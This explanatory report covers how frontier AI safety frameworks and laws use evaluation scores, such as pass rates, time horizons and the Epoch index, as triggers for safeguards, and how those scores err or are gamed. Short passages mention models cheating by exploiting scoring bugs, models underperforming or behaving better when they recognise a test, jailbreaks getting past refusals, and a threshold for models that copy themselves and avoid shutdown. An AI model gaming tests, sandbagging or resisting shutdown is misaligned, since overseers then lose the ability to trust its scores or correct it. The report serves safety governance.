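# Evaluation scores as triggers for safety commitments and legal duties on frontier AI models

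## How a test result becomes an obligation

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers, and some governments that regulate them, have adopted safety rules that take effect only when a model becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing. For instance, a company might promise to guard a model more closely against theft, and to delay its release, once the model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. People in the field call such a promise an *if-then commitment*: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. To apply one, somebody has to find out whether the model has capability X, usually by testing it. A test result can therefore delay a product's release or lead to months of security work.

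These rules concern *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability. The definition is relative, so the models it covers change as the technology improves, and it is hard to make exact. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) placed the frontier close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, but acknowledged that calculating this average would involve many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

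Lawmakers have often based thresholds on *training compute* instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two well-known thresholds. Above 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and 10^26 FLOP was the threshold for reporting duties under a 2023 US executive order. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts compute as an initial filter at most, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less of it and some very large models may be harmless.

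An *evaluation* is a fixed procedure that measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and the *score* is its numerical result. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a commitment or duty begins to apply. The *trigger* is the event that makes the commitment or duty apply, either a score passing a set value or a finding, by the company or an official, that the model has met the threshold. Companies publish their thresholds, tests and safeguards in a *frontier safety framework*, though each company has its own name for the document.

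### The four parts of a rule

Larkspur, an invented company, has a framework that requires staff to give each new model a 200-question test on fixing failed laboratory experiments before release. If the model answers 70% or more correctly, the head of safety will declare the threshold met, and Larkspur will not release the model until outside testers have spent four weeks trying and failing to get weapons advice from it.

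Every rule of this kind has four parts. Here, the *measure* is the 200-question test, the *line* is 70%, the *decision-maker* is the head of safety, and the *consequence* is the delay with outside testing.

A model tested under Larkspur's rule might answer 134 questions correctly on a plain first attempt, or 67%, and the release can go ahead. A colleague then lets the model search the web and try each question several times, and it gets 146, or 73%, which is over the threshold. Larkspur's rule doesn't specify which result counts. The effort to bring out a model's full ability, through prompting, tools or further training, is called *elicitation*, and here it alone decides the outcome. The head of safety therefore has discretion in a task that looked mechanical, and if she is also responsible for the launch date, she has a reason to prefer the 67% result. TheAI developer's promised response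 can also be too vague. If Larkspur had promised only "enhanced safeguards", without listing them, it could choose cheap ones even after everybody agreed that the model was over the threshold.

Early accounts of these rules tended to be vague about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many company policies build on a proposal by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability there means that outsiders can check whether a company keeps its commitments, not who rules on a borderline score. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still considered how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold an open question.

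### Three jobs for a score

Larkspur's rule uses the score itself as the threshold. Two real companies have similar rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), xAI bases its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and Magic, which develops coding models, also sets numerical benchmark thresholds. An outsider with access to the test can check such a rule with little room for dispute. But the score is a good sign of danger only if the test is. A model may reach 70% because it memorised similar questions, and another may be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

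Larkspur could instead write its threshold in words, for example "the model can give a novice the kind of help a trained biologist could give." A score of 73% is then evidence that the head of safety weighs along with whatever else she has. Most companies work this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve published policies, found capability thresholds in nine, and singled out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft, one of the nine, says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is at an early stage.

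A long chain of substitutions separates a threshold written in words from a test score. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes these substitutions for chemical and biological weapons. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant training a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. The difference between the groups is the model's *uplift*. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. They can have volunteers carry out similar laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive. They can put a human expert in the model's place, see at which steps the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and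 biology. Most testing in 2024 was of this simple kind.

Answering questions is much easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly on the test is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser, but one that does well may still fall short. This makes it a *rule-out test*, which can show that a model is below the threshold but not that the model has reached it. Some companies allow for this uncertainty by setting an *alert threshold*, a lower line that prompts closer study or preparation before a model reaches the real one. The Carnegie Endowment describes the gap between the two as a "buffer".

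A low score can also exempt a developer from a duty. Suppose Larkspur sends every new model to outside testers unless it scores below 40%. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act, contains something similar. Its signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A poor result on a simple test could therefore spare a developer a more demanding one, though "conclusively" is a strict standard.

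If a test stops working or disappears, the effect on the duty depends on how the rule uses the score. If the score itself triggers the duty, nothing is left to trigger it. If the score is evidence, the decision-maker has to look for other evidence. If a low score earns an exemption, the duty applies without the exemption.

### Ability and behaviour

Larkspur's 200 questions measure ability. Evaluators also test behaviour, such as whether a model is honest, refuses dangerous requests or resists being shut down. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues distinguished evaluations of dangerous capabilities from evaluations of *alignment*, meaning a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. A high score is usually a warning on a capability test, such as one of weapons knowledge, but reassuring on a behaviour test, such as one of whether the model refuses to share that knowledge.

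Thresholds mostly concern ability, partly out of caution. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it misbehaves on its own. Good behaviour is also easy to remove. The Carnegie Endowment points out that users have repeatedly found patterns of dialogue that get round a model's refusals, and that anyone with a copy of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) may be able to undo its training to refuse.

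Behaviour tests therefore tend to be used in the response to a trigger rather than as the trigger itself. Larkspur's outside testers measure refusal to find out whether the safeguards hold once the model has the ability. But behaviour can also count towards a trigger. In a passage METR quotes, the EU code requires signatories to define their risk tiers by capabilities and allows them to add propensities.

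### From a proposal to the statute book

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR and its advisers worked out what to ask of AI companies. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) gives the core question: which abilities would a company be unprepared to handle safely today if it saw them in its models? METR, then named ARC Evals, published its proposal that September. The proposal allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if it judged the risk from its rivals' continued work unacceptably high, had exhausted other means of preventing it, and told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

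In the same month, Anthropic adopted the first company policy and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic placed the models of the day at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. Level 4 was left to be defined later. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful ones. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024.

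Four days later, the UK and Republic of Korea governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Meta, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In extreme cases, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

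The Seoul text left the design of the rule almost entirely to the signatories. They could define thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or context of use, as long as a breach could be assessed. They would also assign roles and responsibilities themselves, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them. Four more companies joined later.

Legislators then adopted much of the structure of companies' voluntary commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found that the strictest US state bills had failed, while milder ones that mirror industry practice had passed, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A large developer that once chose to publish its thresholds may now be legally required to, though under SB 53 it still sets them itself.

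### The bargain and its weak point

The main attraction of conditional rules is that people who disagree about the future can agree on them. METR aimed its 2023 proposal both at those who wanted a moratorium on AI development and at those who thought it too early to worry. Under such a policy, development continues unless dangerous abilities appear. Painter argues that if the sceptics are right that the dangers are far off or imaginary, the policy requires no intervention. Another argument for conditional rules is that they avoid unnecessary expense. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, opposes requiring the same safeguards for every AI system, since safeguards may be costly and many systems are plainly not dangerous.

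Such a rule requires some work even before the danger is near, because somebody has to run the tests and the safeguards take time to prepare. Advocates count the preparation as a benefit. Painter reports that companies with these policies put more people into security and safety than he thinks they otherwise would, and Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with prompting it to build better filters against weapons-related content. But Painter also describes developers with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean stopping research and putting the whole team on security.

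A more serious difficulty is that companies set thresholds before anyone knows how to measure them. The advocates admitted this from the start. METR's appeal to both camps was conditional on the evaluations being accurate enough, and METR warned that researchers might never build tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. OpenAI opened its 2023 framework by admitting that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short" of what was needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the right threshold and safeguards for a group of possibly serious capabilities were "not clear at present". According to Painter, companies drafting a policy often ask METR which tests can represent each threshold.

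The Carnegie Endowment defends early if-then commitments as prototypes and argues that waiting for better science is also risky, because dangerous abilities could emerge quickly while some safeguards take a long time to develop. That is a good reason to begin early, but it doesn't make it easier to tell whether a model has crossed the early thresholds.

Anthropic's experience with biology supports the objection. In February 2026 the company wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

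Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, although it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers strengthened their safeguards that year after early warnings, or because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would supply evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but by its own account a company can make only a weak case to them when it is unsure whether its model has reached one.

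## The scores in use, how they are calculated and how they err

Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its models had crossed a threshold, partly because of the scores it had to rely on. Five kinds of score come up in safety rules and in arguments about them: pass rates, comparisons with experts, uplift ratios, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each is calculated differently and can be wrong for different reasons.

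### Pass rates and luck

A pass rate, such as the 70% in Larkspur's rule, is the share of tasks or questions that a model gets right. Some behaviour tests calculate a failure rate in the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its November 2026 figures for attempts to get help with biological weapons were 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

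Both kinds of rate depend on how many tries the tester allows. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent: attackers learn from their failures, and some requests never work. Similarly, on a capability test, a model that solves a hard problem one time in five will solve it at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time.

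Chance also affects scores, especially on short tests. Suppose a rule sets its line at 50%, and a model's true pass rate, across all the tasks the testers could have chosen, is 45%. The testers can't run every task, so they pick 40 at random. The model needs 20 passes to reach the line. On average it will get 18, but the typical variation from one set of tasks to another (the standard deviation) is √(40 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 3 passes, so the model reaches the line about one time in three.

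With 400 tasks, the model needs 200 passes and gets 180 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it reaches 200 by luck about one time in forty. The opposite error is worse for safety. A model with a true rate of 55% should trigger the rule, but it falls short about one time in five on the 40-task test and about one time in fifty on the 400-task test.

Longer tests are therefore better, but the most informative tasks are also the slowest and most expensive to write. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts only 31 tasks in METR's software suite that would take a person eight hours or more, even after METR doubled the number. Tasks also tend to come in families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest, so 40 tasks may be only as informative as a much smaller number of unrelated ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*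 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 79 families among the 228 tasks in the METR suite. To stop large families from dominating the result, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, which makes the average fairer but can't add the missing information.

### Comparisons with people

A pass rate alone gives little indication of how hard the tasks are. One remedy is to use skilled people's results on the same tasks as a baseline, as Kwa and colleagues did with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. A model passed a task if its score matched the average score people reached after seven to nine hours of work.

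The result then depends on which people the model is compared with. Kwa and colleagues also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A model might therefore meet a threshold of "performs like a skilled engineer" when compared with the contractors but miss it when compared with the maintainers, so the rule has to specify who the expert is and how well they know the job.

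Researchers calculate an uplift ratio by randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without the model, then dividing one group's success rate or speed by the other's. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used speed. Participants worked with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives an uplift ratio of 1.8.

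Everyone in that pilot used AI, so the 1.8 measures the change from one model to another, which was the pilot's purpose. But if a safety rule always compared a company's new model with its last one, each increase might look small while the total help available to a weapon-maker kept growing.

Trials of dangerous skills also give imprecise results because few novices succeed. In an invented trial where 5 of 50 people succeed without a model and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift ratio is 2, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios that fits the data reasonably well) runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. The model might be slightly unhelpful or might multiply the number of successful novices by five. A company with a threshold at twofold uplift would have spent months on the trial without learning whether the model had reached that threshold. The ratio also leaves out the starting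 success rate. A rise from 1% to 2% and one from 30% to 60% both count as 2, though most people would find the second much more alarming.

Participants' behavior can also make a trial less reliable. METR found that early-2025 AI models slowed experienced software developers down. In the follow-up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The raw results therefore probably understated the true speed-up. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR concluded that its method had become unreliable.

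### METR's time horizon

The time horizon puts ability into units that anybody can picture. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR first pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on each task several times and records each run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. In the version that Kwa and colleagues published, the curve is

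P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses to match the model's record. When a task's length t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer.

For example, if a model has h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, using logarithms to base 2 so that each doubling of task length counts as one step, the curve gives it a 35% chance on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only when the task is as short as 24 minutes. This gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A threshold of "a time horizon of two hours" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the success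 rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself, and that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they manage. A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length, and is not 50% on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the abilities that matter for danger were all in the first third, the average would understate the danger.

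Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Estimates of a model's horizon are very uncertain, especially near the top of the range, where few tasks are hard enough to make the model fail. In February 2026, METR used its earlier suite to estimate Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking the figure literally. If a company had set a threshold at 8 hours, or at 40, Opus 4.6 could have been on either side of it given this result.

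The human times are also unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lacked a valid human time. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if the human times were all wrong by as much as one professional typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, up or down. METR's average also leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%.

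The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Kwa and colleagues had also trusted the trend more than the individual points, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon and leaves the rate of growth about the same. A stable trend helps forecasters but is much less useful to a company with a threshold, which needs to know one particular model's horizon.

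Equal multiples of time may also not mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the METR results with a curve that could bend, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed that range long ago. But if difficulty also levels off somewhere among longer tasks, a small improvement could take a model from well below a threshold to well above it, and an alert threshold set at half the real one would give very little warning.

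### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it does not rely on a single set of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. If enough students take both, the examiners can work out how much harder the first one is.

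Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI estimates all three together, using only a large table of models' scores on each benchmark.

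Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a shallow slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steep slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The steep benchmark separates models near its level very well, but scores on it approach 100% sooner. By the formula, a model at 174 would score about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, where an even better model could hardly score higher.

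The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record at the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anthropic has used the index to judge whether AI progress is speeding up.

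One weakness of the index as a trigger for safeguards is that it measures general ability, while companies' thresholds mostly concern particular dangers. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model built for biology could therefore stay below a threshold on the general index even though it is the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which reduces this problem at least for cyberattacks.

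Some of the index's data come from developers' own announcements, and developers may publish only their better results. Epoch AI tries to correct for this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate the model's ability.

Each value comes with a 90% interval. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval is much narrower than the one around a long time horizon, but a threshold of 148 would still fall inside it. The value can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models, which complicates any rule with a fixed threshold.

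### What the tester gets out of the model

Weak elicitation can distort all of these scores, and it nearly always makes the model look less able than it is.

METR's procedure shows how much work it takes to avoid this. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results of each action, and to fix any failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) to finish the work, and look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Poor testing usually makes scores too low, and undetected cheating is the main exception because it makes them too high.

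The scaffold alone can noticeably change a score. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes and 78. Both models succeeded more often with Vivaria, by a statistically significant margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122, though chance could explain that difference. These gaps are smaller than the uncertainty around each horizon, but they came from a change that nobody intended to help or handicap the models. A tester who deliberately gave a model poor tools could lower its score further.

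A tester can always try to get more out of a model with more attempts, a larger budget, a better scaffold or extra training on similar tasks. The people a safety rule is meant to guard against may eventually do the same, with no time limit. A score from two weeks of testing is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

*Contamination* usually has the opposite effect. Test questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. On a test of dangerous ability, this causes a false alarm, which is expensive but safe. On a behaviour test it is more worrying, because a model that has seen the standard attacks may refuse them and still comply with a new one.

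Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason, and METR uses only providers that agree not to keep data from its private tasks. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, which are common. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently or perform below their ability. METR reported in early 2026 that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are.

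### From the test to real work

Even a careful test with fresh questions may measure the wrong thing. Most automated tests use tasks with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, but most jobs are messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

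The November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models that can finish a day's programming to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have almost the same score at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a rule based on the index would have treated them alike. On Epoch AI's own tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

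The largest estimate of the gap comes from the commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do on work inside the two companies. Naam compared these data with the time horizons predicted from the same models' ECI values. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are somewhat doubtful, because converting ECI points into hours relies on an old relationship between two uncertain scales, and the tasks that employees give a model are a different selection from the ones METR wrote. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings, and the conversion error would have to be enormous to close it.

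It would be a mistake for a safety rule to discount all scores. A score that exaggerates how much of an engineer's job a model can do may still be accurate about a well-defined subtask, and some dangerous work, such as finding a flaw in a program, has an answer that the attacker can check. A person can also handle the messy parts and leave the rest to the model. Whether a test overstates or understates the danger depends on which part of the work is dangerous, and general-purpose tests were not designed to identify that part.

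### When a low score is worth money

The errors described so far are unintentional. Scores can also mislead because people try to influence them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the familiar cases, the scores are inflated. For example, a school under pressure to raise its exam results drills its pupils on past papers, and their results improve more than their education does. AI developers have a similar reason to tune their models to popular benchmarks, since high scores attract customers.

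Developers usually benefit from high scores, but a capability threshold reverses that incentive. If a score of 50% on a weapons test means a delayed launch and months of security work, the developer benefits when its model scores 49%. The same company may therefore try hard to raise its model's coding score while having good reason to be satisfied with a poor result in virology.

A developer could legitimately keep a model's score below a threshold by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, so that the model knows less. If outsiders can't easily restore the knowledge, the rule has worked. Training the model to fail the sort of question that appears in the test is much less helpful, because it lowers the score but leaves most of the ability intact. An even easier way to get a low score is to test the model half-heartedly. This needn't involve dishonesty, since a team will look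 for a fault in the test after an alarming result but may accept a convenient one without checking further.

A developer can also exploit chance by repeating a test and reporting only the lowest score. In the earlier example, a model with a true pass rate of 55% had about a one-in-five chance of falling short of a 50% line on a 40-task test. If the company runs three such tests, each with new tasks, and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about one in two. If the rule instead counts any score that reaches the line, a model with a true rate of 45% would trigger it about two times in three over three tests. A rule can avoid both problems by stating, before anybody sees the results, how many runs there will be and that all of them count.

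In behaviour tests, the developer again has the usual incentive to score well, because a good score makes the model look safe. A company that knows which attacks the testers will use can train the model against them, which improves the score without showing whether the model would resist other attacks.

### Margins, retests and outside testers

The usual protection against a misleading score is a safety margin between the alert threshold and the real one. Suppose the real threshold is 50% on a 40-task test, and the company promises to act at 40%. The margin reduces the chance that a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% scores too low to trigger action, from more than four in ten to about one in thirteen. But with the margin, a model with a true rate of 35% sets off the alert about three times in ten, and repeated false alarms will tempt the company to raise the alert threshold.

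A company can easily calculate a margin for sampling noise, but it has to guess the margin for weak elicitation because nobody knows how much better the model might have done. It might base that guess on how much scores improved the last time somebody built better tools.

The margin also has to allow for progress between tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so a company that tests every six months would need an alert threshold below a third of the real one to get any warning. Testing every three months reduces the growth between tests to 1.8-fold. These are average rates, and growth between two releases can be faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. These estimates imply 2.4-fold growth, compared with the 1.6-fold that a 3.6-month doubling time would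 predict. Some of the jump may be noise, given the uncertainty interval around the Opus 4.6 figure, but the company would have had to decide what to do before anyone could tell.

Frequent retesting would help, including for models already on the market, because a better scaffold can make an old model more capable without new training. Time and staff limit how often models can be retested. METR says a single time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, much of it spent restarting broken runs and reviewing suspected cheating. Each new round also raises the risk that the questions will leak.

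Outside testers address the incentive problem more directly because they don't lose money when a launch is delayed, but they depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, METR examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to its summary (METR, 2026), METR was unpaid, used the model through an interface Anthropic provided, and had only some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The summary directs readers to a later assessment for a fuller picture, since that assessment drew on much more internal information.

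A tester also has to take some information from the developer on trust. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a list of questions called an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading. This was better than having no answers, but they came from the company with the most to gain from a low score.

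Outside evaluators also cannot test every model. METR warns that it may skip some releases, and in May 2026 it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Gray Swan covers many more models, with 78 reports by early December 2026, but it tests them as developers release them, which is too late to delay a launch. An outside evaluator lacks a developer's motive for a low score, but with a few weeks and limited access it will often get weaker performance from a model than the developer could, which can make a low score more likely.

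## Company policies that name a test and a number

A few companies have written a particular score on a particular test into their safety policies. Anthropic did so in 2023, the coding company Magic in 2024 and xAI in 2025. Most companies instead used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. When the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, eight earned 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds.

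### Five tasks and ten tries

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set a numerical threshold for one of the two dangers that would move a model to AI Safety Level 3. The danger was a model that could copy itself to other computers, gather money and avoid being shut down. Anthropic wanted a warning well before a model could do this, so it planned to test simpler skills that such a model would need. A model would reach the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass on a task.

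Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders for the final set, so "at least half" meant at least three. One task required the model to find and exploit a security flaw in a practice server, and another to write a program that would spread across a small network of almost unprotected machines. A third was ordinary programming, adding an administrator's page to the web toolkit Flask. Each task was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours.

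Anthropic deliberately set a low bar of one success in ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily. If a model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent, it will pass any one task about 65% of the time and reach the threshold of three tasks out of five about 77% of the time. Even a model with a 5% chance on each attempt would reach that threshold about a third of the time.

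Anthropic also answered most of the questions that Larkspur's invented rule left open. Testers had to use the best elicitation methods they knew, train the model on similar tasks and train it not to refuse. They could spend about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Somebody would read the records of failed attempts to check whether the testing software was at fault. If a model had memorised a task, the testers would substitute a new one of similar difficulty.

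Anthropic measured the safety margin in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the line so that a model on it would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the line on one test and has almost four times the effective compute by the next, which is still within the sixfold margin. But Anthropic gave no calculation to show that passing half of the tasks corresponds to a sixfold gap.

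If a model reached the trigger score before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, revise the policy with its board's approval and resume training. If the model was close to the real threshold, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If the model was already past that threshold, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

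*Responsible Scaling*, from the US think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic used the same line in its report on Claude 3, and objects that the line is hard to relate to the risk to society. It proposes limiting the risk itself, such as to a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. That limit would apply to what people care about, but no test produces such a probability, so a company would have to estimate it from evidence about as indirect as the five tasks.

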